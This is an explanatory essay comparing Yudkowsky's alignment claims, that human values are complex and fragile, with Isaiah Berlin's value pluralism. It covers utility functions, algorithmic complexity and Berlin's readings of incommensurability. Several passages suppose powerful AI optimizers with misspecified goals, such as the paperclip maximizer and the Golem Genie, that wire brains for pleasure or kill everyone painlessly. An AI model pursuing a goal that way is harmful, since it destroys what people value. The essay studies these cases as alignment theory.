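# Complexity of Human Value and Value Pluralism: Two Different Claims

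## What do the two claims say, and what terms do they need?

Complexity of value and value pluralism are claims about what people care about. The first comes from AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to act well by human standards. The second comes from moral and political philosophy, where its best-known advocate is Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a British philosopher and historian of ideas. Because the two sound alike, a reader who knows one can easily assume the other adds nothing.

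### The two claims

The complexity claim is that human values contain so much information that no short rule captures them. In *Complexity of value* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says that if an AI had to do the right thing without ever looking at human beings again for guidance, the part of its program that sets its goals would have to be long. The measure of length here is algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A related claim, fragility of value, is that a powerful AI working from a slightly wrong description of human values would lose most of what matters.

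Berlin claimed that there are many genuine goods and that they conflict, so having one in full can rule out having another in full. On his view, no common measure settles how much of one is worth how much of another. He concluded from these conflicts that the "perfect whole", a state in which all good things exist together in full, is incoherent as well as unattainable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Isaiah Berlin* lists some of the conflicts he had in mind: liberty with equality or public order, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness.

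Both claims can apply to a single person, so neither is about disagreement between people. Someone living alone on an island could have values too intricate to describe briefly. Berlin said in a 1988 address, printed in The New York Review of Books, that values can clash "within the breast of a single individual".

The two claims sound alike because both reject the view that everything people care about comes down to one simple principle. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky complains of people who think they have discovered "the One Great Moral Principle", from which all other values follow. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin calls the belief in "some single formula" for human ends "demonstrably false". Both could answer someone who holds that happiness is the only thing worth wanting by pointing to truth, friendship or freedom.

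In the second half of his sentence, Berlin describes the formula he rejects as one by which "all the diverse ends of men can be harmoniously realized". He objects to the promise of harmony, so on his view a formula of ten thousand pages that promised every good in full would be as false as a formula of one line. Yudkowsky objects instead to how short the formula is. A few lines after his complaint, he remarks that a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) "can contain an arbitrary number of terms", and nothing in his essay counts against a very long one.

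### What a perfect description would leave open

We can distinguish the two claims by asking what objections would remain if someone wrote down a perfect description of human values, however long it had to be.

If an engineer already had a complete and correct description of human values, the complexity claim would pose no further problem, because the claim is only that the description is long. Fragility wouldn't matter either, since it concerns what happens when the description is slightly wrong. The engineer would still have to build a machine that acts on the description, which might be very hard, but the complexity claim isn't about that difficulty.

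If Berlin is right, even a perfect description of human values would leave conflicts between them. One of his examples is an artist who, to create a masterpiece, leads a life that plunges his family into misery. The description would fully explain why the masterpiece is worth having and why the family's welfare is worth protecting, but the artist still could not have both. Berlin would object to treating the description as a plan for a world in which such choices no longer arise.

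On some readings, Berlin would object to more than that. Suppose the description were a rule that, for any two situations, ranks one as better or both as equally good. A stricter pluralist denies that any such rule is correct. A true account of human values would leave some pairs of situations unranked, because no ranking of them is correct. Berlin's readers disagree about whether his words go this far, and stating their disagreement exactly requires some vocabulary from philosophy and economics.

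### Ends and means

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky describes someone who wants chocolate and puts his car keys in his pocket so he can drive to the supermarket for some. When he hears that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys out again. The keys had only instrumental value, because he wanted them for what they would lead to. Something has final value if people want it for its own sake and not only for what it leads to.

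The same essay gives another example, in which a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe the injection would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish for her to live does not depend on a further expectation in that way.

Alignment writers usually say "terminal value" for final value, and *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a reference page of the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "terminal" as another word for "intrinsic". Philosophers sometimes distinguish intrinsic value from final value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss the proposal that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, while its final value is the value it has for its own sake. For example, a widow may treasure her wedding ring for its own sake even though an identical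 ring from a shop would mean nothing to her. The term "final value" covers this case without requiring us to settle which of the ring's properties are internal.

Both claims are about final values. A thousand objects useful only for staying healthy would not support Berlin's claim or show that the *ends* of human life take long to describe.

### Rankings

A preference ordering is a person's ranking of options from worst to best, with ties allowed.

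The first is completeness. A person's ordering is complete if, for any two options A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A. A complete ordering therefore gives one of three verdicts on any pair: A is better, B is better, or, if both conditions hold, they are equally good. People cannot always give one of these verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) mentions a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Her indecision is different from a tie. A shopper who compares two identical tins of soup finds them equally good and can pick either without a thought.

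Transitivity, the second property, requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The same entry gives an example of what can go wrong without it. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She enters a shop with A. The dealer gives her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

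### Utility functions

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It is a bookkeeping device for a ranking. Take someone who likes bananas best, then oranges, then apples. *u*(banana) = 3, *u*(orange) = 2 and *u*(apple) = 1 will record this. So will 300, 2 and 1, as *Utility*, a chapter of online notes on behavioural economics, points out. The 300 does not mean that the banana is a hundred times as good as it was under the first set of numbers. All the numbers have to do is stand in the right order:

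*u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) exactly when B is at least as good as A.

The word "utility" misleads people because it once meant an amount of pleasure and still suggests usefulness in everyday English. In the modern sense, utility numbers are derived from a person's ranking of options. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* points out that people would laugh if you asked how many units of happiness they would get from a banana, but they can tell you whether they would prefer a banana to an apple. With enough answers about preferences, an economist can construct the numbers.

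A utility function need not include happiness or any other single good. Yudkowsky considers a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. A utility function can describe her choice by giving a higher number to "my son lives and I die" than to "I live and my son dies". It need not include her feelings. Another person's function might contain separate entries for friendship, knowledge, fairness, fresh air and several thousand other things.

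The complexity claim is about the length of the rule that assigns utility numbers to options, which may be short or very long. The stricter reading of Berlin is about the ranking those numbers are meant to record. For a finite set of options, a utility function that records the ranking exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. If the true ranking of human goods leaves some pairs unranked, no utility function of any length can record it faithfully.

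### Optimizers

Alignment writers care about utility functions because of what a machine might do with one. An optimizer is a system that searches through the actions open to it and takes the one that scores highest. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* works through a tiny case. There are two outcomes, the sister lives (utility 1) or she dies (utility 0), and two actions. With penicillin her chance of living is 0.9, and without it 0.3. The score of an action, its expected utility, is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

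- penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- no penicillin: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The optimizer gives the penicillin.

When outcomes depend on chance, the numbers must show how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how to find these distances. A traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. If she finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 0.75. Even these numbers come from her preferences between options and lotteries, not from measuring her enjoyment.

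The procedure includes no check on whether the utility function is a good one. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that "just chooses whichever action leads to the greatest number of paperclips" (Yudkowsky, *Value is Fragile*, 2009). The description can also apply to a real system that contains no written table of scores. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines an argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems would behave *as if* they maximised expected utility, whatever their internal workings.

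*Complexity of value* explains why an optimizer's power matters, using the example of a machine whose utility function includes happiness but not freedom. If the machine can change the world only slightly, it may well give people a little more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. To an onlooker, it would seem to value both. A much more powerful machine has many more actions to choose from, and the one with the highest score fills the world with brains set to maximum happiness. Freedom has only instrumental value under this utility function, and the more powerful machine has a more effective way to produce happiness.

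### One ultimate value or several

Value monism is the view that there is one ultimate value to which all others reduce. Value pluralism is the view that there are several ultimate values, which do not reduce to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Value Pluralism* (2006) warns against classifying people as monists or pluralists by counting the things they praise. A monist can love painting, books and old friends, as long as she thinks their goodness all derives from one ultimate value, such as pleasure. For example, she may hold that painting is good because it produces beauty and reading because it produces knowledge, and that beauty and knowledge are good because each contributes to pleasure.

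A single word can also cover several values. Someone may say that only well-being ultimately matters, and then explain that well-being consists of pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. If these three share no further property that makes them good, this person is a pluralist despite naming only one value.

Pluralism in this basic sense is the view that there are several ultimate values. Berlin's version is stronger because it adds that these values conflict and lack a common measure. A philosopher can accept the first claim without the last. For example, James Griffin, whom the entry on value pluralism discusses, denies that values are impossible to compare just because there are several of them.

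A pluralist can use a utility function, even though it gives every outcome a single number, because that number is not a good that anybody pursues. Suppose a function adds up separate scores for friendship and knowledge, each with its own weight. Friendship and knowledge are still two ultimate values, neither of them good for the sake of the other or of the total, so the function is compatible with pluralism in the basic sense. But its weights fix exactly how much knowledge makes up for the loss of a friend, and Berlin denied that any such general rate exists. He wrote in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that to suppose all values lie on one scale is to treat moral decision as something "which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

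## What does it mean to say that human values are complex and fragile?

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky answers people who propose one short goal as all a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) would need. He replies, "But a utility function doesn't have to be simple," and adds that insofar as people have values at all, "there are lots of them—high Kolmogorov complexity" (Kolmogorov complexity is another name for algorithmic complexity). He assumes without argument that a person's values form the complete ordering that a utility function needs, which a stricter reader of Berlin would not take for granted.

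The essay ends with the claim that you should no more expect to fit human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what compression is and what sort of file human values resemble.

### The shortest program

The algorithmic complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A one-line program can print a file that repeats 01 for a million binary digits, so that file has a complexity of perhaps a few hundred bits. A file of the same length that records a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the file will print it. About the best anybody can do is write a program that contains the whole record and prints it.

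A file can look patternless and still be simple. For example, the first million digits of π look random to most people, but a few lines of code can produce them. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a tower of *k* 2s, each the exponent of the one below it. This number is extremely long in binary even when *k* is small, but describing it takes only the value of *k* and the rule for building the tower.

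The choice of programming language makes little difference to the measured length, because a program in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, and the translator's length is the same for every program. No procedure can find the length of the shortest program for every file. Finding a short program for a file shows that the file is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A short formula that got human values right would therefore refute the complexity claim. Defenders of the claim have to argue from the failure of the formulas people have tried and from what we know about where values come from.

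### What has to be long

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky makes an exception for indirect instructions, such as "Find out what people want and do that." These instructions can be short, but an AI following them keeps getting its information about values from human beings, so the complexity claim does not imply that they would fail. In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky calls them "meta" solutions. One example is an AI that notices ambiguities in what people have taught it and asks about them. Another is coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

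Yudkowsky makes another exception for programs that are short but unusable. Suppose a tiny program could pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories, going through a hundred billion intelligent species until it reached one much like us. Taken literally, human values would then have low algorithmic complexity, just as the digits of π do. He sets the case aside because the program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard all those thinking beings. His stated claim is therefore more practical than "high Kolmogorov complexity" suggests. He claims that nobody using feasible and acceptable methods of building AI can reliably find a short, direct statement of goals that would lead the AI to achieve enough of what is valuable.

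He derives this from three narrower claims. Intrinsic complexity is the claim that what we value consists of many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates. Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle will fail, and that no short instruction will match them by luck. Fragility is the claim that capturing only the most important part of our values would not secure most of the benefit. The argument needs this third claim because, if the most important tenth of human values were enough to secure nine-tenths of the benefit, engineers could write down only that tenth.

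### A list of goods, and what each item leaves unsaid

The evidence for intrinsic complexity starts with the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, freedom, adventure, being well thought of, and fairness in how goods and evils are distributed. Yudkowsky says that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python code, because it has more than one item and many of the items seem to lack any short definition that would separate their valuable forms from their worthless ones. His argument depends almost entirely on the missing definitions, since two dozen goods with one-line definitions would fit on the page.

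Yudkowsky imagines programmers trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, to show what a definition would involve. The AI first proposes a universe packed with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human being in a holodeck, the simulated-reality room from *Star Trek*. The programmers explain that people want their beliefs to be true and their friends to be real, so the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each correction gives the AI a fact it could not have worked out from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example", useful only for the intuition. He thinks writing a rule for worthwhile happiness would be at least as hard as writing one for telling which pictures contain cats. Machines now recognise cats using rules they learned from examples,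 so the comparison suggests that values are hard to write down by hand but leaves open whether a machine could learn them.

Yudkowsky also thinks that factual reasoning, unlike values, has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and because those tasks relied on the same core as physics does, their descendants could discover general relativity. If values had such a core, a machine that learned to answer a few moral questions correctly might be able to work out the rest. He expects instead that the next question will depend on some further fact that the earlier answers don't contain.

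### Could a clever principle shorten the list?

For incompressibility, he begins with a counting argument about strings of 1,000 bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such strings. Shortening one of them to 990 bytes means finding a program of 990 bytes that prints it. There are 2⁷⁹²⁰ programs of that length, and each prints at most one string. Even if every program printed a different string of the right size, the share of strings we could shorten this way would be

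2⁷⁹²⁰ ÷ 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 1 ÷ 2⁸⁰,

or about one in a million billion billion. Adding in all the programs shorter than 990 bytes raises the share by less than half a per cent. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* proves the general rule, that fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can lose more than *c* bits. Yudkowsky gives a bound of 1 in 1,024, which is true but much too modest. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, it is the bound for saving ten bits, and the example saves ten bytes. For a principle that fits into ten bytes, the share is 1 in 2⁷⁹²⁰.

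The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to strings drawn at random. Ordinary compression programs can shrink a thousand bytes of English prose because English has patterns, and centuries of planetary positions can be reduced to a few laws of motion. We can't learn from counting whether human values have patterns like these or are closer to random coin tosses. Yudkowsky claims only that the arithmetic creates a presumption against proposed principles, and he grants that there is "no central demonstration" that every one of them must fail. He compares arguing against such proposals to explaining why a lottery ticket won't win to someone who keeps coming up with new reasons why it will (*What is human morals and metamorals?*, among the reader comments on *Value is Fragile*).

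To get more than a presumption, we have to look at the proposals themselves. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to finding better ways to compress what we perceive. *Fake Utility Functions* considers a proposal to reduce it to complexity. Asked about a mother's love for her child, the proposal's defender answers that a superintelligence would see how complex the relationship is and so would encourage it. But a machine that sought complexity would check whether anything else was more complex. The defence also recommends complexity because it leads to parental love, which treats the love as the thing that matters. A believer in the principle would instead have to say that the love matters only because it is complex, and that we could do without it if it became simpler.

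Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test whole moral theories in a similar way. They imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what its owner tells it. In fifty years the genie will ask you for a consistent set of moral principles and then enforce them throughout the universe for ever, with immense power and no common sense. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one perfect moment. If you define pleasure by what neuroscientists have found in human brains, it may rebuild our brains so that lying motionless on the ground is bliss. If you tell it to minimise suffering, it kills everyone painlessly. If you tell it to satisfy desires, it may find it easier to change the desires than the world, especially since people's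 desires often conflict.

These cases work only if the outcomes dismay the reader, and a sufficiently committed hedonist could approve of the universe of tiny blissful minds. They also cover only some moral theories. Muehlhauser and Helm name about a dozen others they have not examined, from rule utilitarianism to Kantian ethics, and invite readers to test them the same way.

Muehlhauser and Helm look to cognitive science for firmer evidence. In one experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the explanation. Most of the men didn't notice, and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. This is good evidence that people do not know the reasons for their own preferences, which makes the preferences hard to specify. It does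 not show that a full description of them would be long, because someone can be wrong about a very simple preference. The neuroscience doesn't show this either. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, brains combine a habit-based way of assigning value with a goal-directed one, and the values they assign shift with attention and with whether a person feels they own the thing. That mechanism is complicated, but a complicated mechanism can serve a simple goal, as the electronics in a modern central-heating system do when they keep a house at 20 degrees.

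### Where so many values would come from

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains why human values would be more like coin tosses than like planets. Natural selection favours genes by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of a creature's genes it and its relatives pass on. Yet humans care about more than this. They eat for reasons other than reproduction, they use contraception, and before the twentieth century nobody even had the concept of inclusive fitness.

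Yudkowsky's reason is that animals evolved rewards long before they evolved foresight. An animal brain cannot work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring, but it can find fat delicious. Over millions of years, natural selection gave animals many such rewards, each for something that had tended to go along with reproduction: food, sex, allies, status, helping siblings, finding things out. When brains that could plan ahead appeared, they planned how to get these rewards. Natural selection works by small changes and cannot redesign a brain from scratch, so it did not replace the whole collection with one explicit goal, as a human engineer might have. In Yudkowsky's words, "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire", and people now enjoy chocolate, sex with birth control and recordings of Bach whether or not these help spread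 their genes.

On this account, a mother's love for her daughter and a daughter's love for her mother are separate parts of the brain's design, and neither woman derived her love from another value. Reproduction explains why both loves exist, but neither woman loves the other for the sake of reproduction.

One reader of *Value is Fragile* disputed this last step in *What is human morals and metamorals?*. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts. If all 8,000 were lost, he argued, you could rebuild them as long as you knew that the aim was to win at chess. Human values might likewise be "implementation details" of a simpler target. Another reader replied that whether the loss matters depends on whose perspective you take. If Deep Blue had enjoyed each part for its own sake, whether or not it won, losing them would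 have been a disaster for Deep Blue, even if its programmers hardly minded. People are in that position with respect to evolution. Hardly anyone who learns that love's biological function is reproduction concludes that donating to a sperm bank would serve just as well.

The evolutionary story gives good reason to expect that humans have many separate impulses. It gives less reason to expect that each impulse is hard to describe, because "sweet things taste good" is a short sentence. It also does not establish which of our impulses deserve to count as values.

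### Nine digits out of ten

*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains fragility with a telephone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits of Eliezer Yudkowsky's number correctly, you do not reach somebody 90 per cent similar to him. Similarly, Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it. The missing 50 bytes could be the ones that require somebody to be conscious of the happiness.

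Complexity does not imply fragility, so the claim that human values are fragile needs its own evidence. A large photograph contains millions of bits of information, but you can still see who is in it if you black out a twentieth of the picture. A ten-digit number is fragile even though it is very simple, holding only about 33 bits.

*Value is Fragile* describes three imagined minds, each with nearly all of human value. One lacks boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds the best experience it can and repeats it forever. Another wants all the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether this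 third mind is possible. He concludes that leaving out any one of several values would destroy all the value of the future, but he expressly denies that this is true of every value. This is a more careful claim than his telephone number analogy suggests.

Yudkowsky argues that most possible optimizers would explore only for as long as it helped them find better options, then stay with the best one they had found. He is answering the objection that any intelligent machine would get bored too, since a mind that never tries anything new will miss better options. People want novelty for its own sake, even after exploring has stopped being useful, and he thinks this is because of how they happened to evolve.

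How much we lose by omitting a value depends on how values combine, as Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to the online forum LessWrong, explains in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. He suggests that most of our values do not grow much with resources. A person can use only so many friends, even with a galaxy's resources. Suppose friendship can contribute at most 10 points to a future and pleasure a million. If the two add, a machine that ignores friendship can still get 1,000,000 points out of 1,000,010. If they multiply, so that each is worth something only when the other is present, the same machine gets zero. Dai concludes that if values add and only a few of them keep growing with resources, an AI with just those few could give us almost everything we want. He notes that this conclusion fails for values that multiply.

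Yudkowsky's imagined minds are persuasive to the extent that the value each one lacks multiplies the others. Consciousness seems to work this way, since happiness that nobody feels has no value. It is less clear that boredom does, because somebody who thinks the billionth repetition of a wonderful afternoon is as good as the first will see no loss in the repeating mind's future. All three minds also lack a value entirely, which is a bigger mistake than giving it slightly the wrong weight. MIRI comes closer to a small mistake by imagining aliens who feel boredom, but much less than we do, and predicts that they too might use most of their computing power on a single experience.

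### Would the complexity survive reflection?

Dai raised a more basic objection with other LessWrong contributors in 2011. The evolutionary story is about impulses, and people do not endorse all their impulses. Suppose our real values are the ones we would hold in reflective equilibrium, the state somebody reaches after adjusting their principles and particular judgments until the two fit together. Much of the complexity that evolution left in us might then turn out to be mere behaviour that we would drop on reflection, and the values that remained could be simple.

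When someone asked whether he would really give up boredom, Dai said he might, since he sometimes wishes he got bored less easily. When he asked himself why a future without boredom put him off, he found that he dislikes things that are too easy, and that behind this dislike was a wish to be seen as someone who enjoys a challenge. That wish did not seem to him a good basis for a future.

Other contributors answered that human values are unlikely to be simple, because only a few of the values a creature could have are simple, and a human brain is full of accidental detail. One of them argued that expecting a short summary of the brain is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and arrange itself in a grid. Dai replied that some of the detail is clearly irrelevant, such as the cursing that Tourette's syndrome can cause or how easily a given person gets addicted to gambling.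 His opponents therefore needed to argue that much of the rest is relevant. I would go further than Dai. Many people who reflect on ethics look for unity and discard whatever spoils it, so the values they reach are not a random draw from all possible values.

A better answer is that holding a value often gives a person reason to keep it. Somebody who loves their children and wants them safe will not readily agree, on reflection, to stop caring about them, and somebody who wants a varied life will see a reason to keep wanting it. One contributor objected that holding a belief can also give a person reason to keep it, and that this is no reason to think the belief true. That is a fair point about what people ought to value, but the answer still holds as a prediction of what they will value after reflecting. The results may differ between people, though. Someone who starts out wary of oversimplifying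 their values could end up with a long list, and someone who starts with a taste for simplicity could end up with a short one, without either necessarily having made a mistake.

The complexity claim is meant to cover values after reflection. MIRI applies it to "even idealized human preferences" in reflective equilibrium, but gives no separate argument for doing so. Other proponents have been less sure. An earlier version of the wiki article by Yudkowsky allows that the morally relevant values might form a manageable subset of all our values. Muehlhauser and Helm argue at length that present values are complex, but say that the values we would reach by reflection "might be simpler and easier to specify". They ask whether a person who could choose their own preferences would still want regular doses of ice cream.

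Part of the disagreement is about what morality is. A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* observes that complex value fits the view that value depends on human nature, because human nature is complicated. Simple value, the commenter says, fits moral realism, the view that some moral facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, because we usually expect fundamental facts to be simple. The commenter cites a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7 per cent anti-realism. Another commenter replies that the gap was much narrower among specialists, at 42.5 to 38.2 per cent. The figures don't show which view is right, and a realist may believe in many independent moral facts, but the level of support for realism is a reason not to treat complexity as obvious. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can definitively establish his claim without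 first settling what moral claims are about.

### Paperclips are complicated too

Even supposedly simple theories get longer when someone writes them out. In the discussion that Dai started, one contributor pointed out that a utilitarian who wants to maximise pleasure must still specify what counts as pleasure, whether a machine feels ten times as much of it when it stores a number ten times as large, how to compare infinite worlds, and whether to go by the total or the average. Dai saw that this changes the claim. If every set of values is complex once we spell it out, then complexity doesn't set human values apart, and it has little to do with the many separate desires that evolution gave us.

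Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes the same point with maximising paperclips, the standard example of a simple goal. An AI with this goal needs to know whether staples count, or C-clamps, or paperclips 20 nanometres long that could never hold a sheet of paper. It also needs to know whether simulated paperclips count, and whether a paperclip is still a paperclip once the AI has used up all the paper and people. Showing it a sample and asking for more things "like this" does not help, because the programmer still has to specify how they should be alike.

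Petersen draws a hopeful conclusion from this. If nobody can write a complex goal into a machine in advance, a superintelligence will have to learn its goal, and he thinks it could do so only by looking for coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs. A coherent agent respects the goals of its own earlier and later versions. Software can be copied and rewritten, which blurs the distinction between its earlier versions and its designers, so the machine would take its designers' intentions into account and, by the same reasoning, those of other people. He thinks this comes close to ethical reasoning, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also identifies the main gap in his argument, which is that a programmer might be able to define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy and its shape, within fixed tolerances. In that case, he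 writes, "we would still be in serious trouble", because the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal.

That gap also limits how far his example weakens the complexity claim. Many of his questions are hard because they ask what people want paperclips for, so some of the complexity of "paperclip" comes from human purposes. A programmer who doesn't care about those purposes can answer the questions by tossing a coin. Whether or not staples end up counting as paperclips, the machine will fill the world with small pieces of bent wire. A programmer who used a coin to settle the questions about worthwhile happiness could end up with the wire in the pleasure centre instead of worthwhile happiness.

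## What did Isaiah Berlin mean by value pluralism?

Berlin never set out his pluralism as a system. He explained it in lectures, in essays on dead thinkers and in letters to people who had misread him, and he usually started from the view he was against, which he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a monist in Berlin's sense assumes that:

- every genuine question has one true answer, and all other answers are errors;
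- there is a dependable path to the true answer, even if nobody has found it yet;
- the true answers are all compatible and form a single whole.

If a judge must decide whether to punish a starving man who stole bread, a monist thinks there is one right decision, and that reason, science or scripture could in principle reveal it. On this view, once we knew the right decision, we would also see that it met every legitimate requirement of both justice and mercy.

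Monism in this sense is broader than the view that there is one ultimate value. In the last part of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin illustrates the monist faith with the French philosopher Condorcet's remark that nature binds truth, happiness and virtue together "as by an indissoluble chain". Condorcet names three goods and does not try to reduce them to one. Berlin objects to Condorcet's belief that the three never conflict.

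True statements cannot contradict each other, which gives the belief that everything fits together some of its appeal. But the values those statements describe can still conflict. "Justice is good" and "mercy is good" can both be true even if a judge who gives a thief one of them in full cannot give him the other.

### The claims inside his pluralism

Berlin's own view combines five claims.

Berlin held that there are many ultimate values. In a passage reprinted in Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he says that the values a person can pursue while remaining recognisably human are finite in number, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". The exact number clearly didn't matter to him, but it did matter that each value is worth pursuing for its own sake, and not as a means to some other value.

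He held that these values conflict. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, his 1988 lecture accepting the Agnelli Prize, he wrote that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". When the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh took him to mean that every conflict is permanent, Berlin corrected him in *More Explaining*, a collection of his letters: "not all, only some". A man who lacks the resources to become both a first-class doctor and a splendid athlete might manage it with more resources. But no reform would have helped Sophocles' Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king who has forbidden it. And nobody can act spontaneously while planning everything with care, because the two ideas exclude each other.

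Berlin held that at least some values lack a common measure. This is the point of his remark about the slide rule, an instrument engineers used to calculate by sliding one marked scale along another. If all values lay on one scale, he argues, we could find the highest by inspection, and this would "falsify our knowledge that men are free agents". This argument is rather weak. A smoker who knows that giving up would be better for him is still free to light another cigarette, so a right answer need not take away anybody's freedom. Berlin's appeal to experience is stronger, since nobody has produced such a scale.

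Berlin also held that no general procedure settles conflicts between values. This goes beyond the lack of a common measure, because people with no unit for comparing liberty with comfort could still adopt a rule that liberty always comes first and comfort only breaks ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter, then by their second. Berlin is famous as a defender of liberty, but he gave it no such priority. He denied that it is "the sole, or even the dominant, criterion of social action", and pointed out that we make children go to school and forbid public executions. He said that when one person's freedom has to give way to another's, it is "not always for reasons which can be clearly stated".

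Finally, he held that a perfect whole is incoherent. This follows from conflict alone, provided that at least one conflict is built into the goods themselves. If economists discovered an exact rate of exchange between spontaneity and careful planning, they could calculate the best mixture, but it would still contain less than the full amount of each. Berlin needs the further claim that goods lack a common measure to show that no calculation can tell us which mixture to choose.

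Berlin's case for conflict between values is less conclusive than he makes it sound. He says in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that, without some guarantee of harmony in advance, we have to go by ordinary experience, which gives us "no warrant for supposing" that all good things are reconcilable. This lack of warrant doesn't prove that they are irreconcilable, yet by the end of the same paragraph he calls the belief in a harmonising formula demonstrably false.

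Much of Berlin's passion in these pages comes from what he thought belief in a "final solution" allows people to do. If some future state would realise every human end without conflict, nobody living in it would have to choose between ends, and the freedom to choose would lose its importance. Any method of bringing that state nearer would then seem justified, however much freedom it took away, because no present loss could outweigh a complete and permanent good. People who are certain of this future can therefore sacrifice others with a clear conscience. If the perfect state is incoherent, the sacrifice can achieve at most a partial good, and it gives up other goods to do so. Someone who expects only a large improvement can still argue that it justifies a sacrifice, but they have to say how large and how likely the improvement is, which a believer in perfection never has to do.

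### Three readings of "incommensurable"

Berlin writes that human goals are "many, not all of them commensurable", but he doesn't say what he means by "commensurable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak, a moderate and a radical reading.

On the weak reading, values have no common unit but have the same order of importance in every case. Someone might think that knowledge always matters more than comfort without being able to say how many times more. A few of Berlin's remarks suggest this reading. He describes with approval a liberal tradition in which a minimum of personal freedom "must on no account be violated", and he said in 1988 that "The first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering." But protecting a minimum of liberty, or putting the worst suffering first, does not rank all values against one another. Above that minimum, Berlin is willing to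 give up liberty for schooling or public order, so he must mean something stronger.

On the moderate reading, there is also no fixed order of values and no single scale or principle for measuring them, but people can still compare them in particular cases. The slide-rule passage fits this reading, as does Berlin's denial in a 1994 essay that values have a "common currency". Elsewhere he makes or allows comparisons. He justifies compulsory schooling by arguing that ignorance is worse for us than the restraint needed to prevent it, which is a judgment about how much liberty is worth in one case. He told Parekh that people can argue about incompatible values and that values can be "painfully weighed". In the 1988 lecture he says of such conflicts that "The concrete situation is almost everything", which would be odd to say if the details of a situation never gave anyone a reason to choose one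 option over another.

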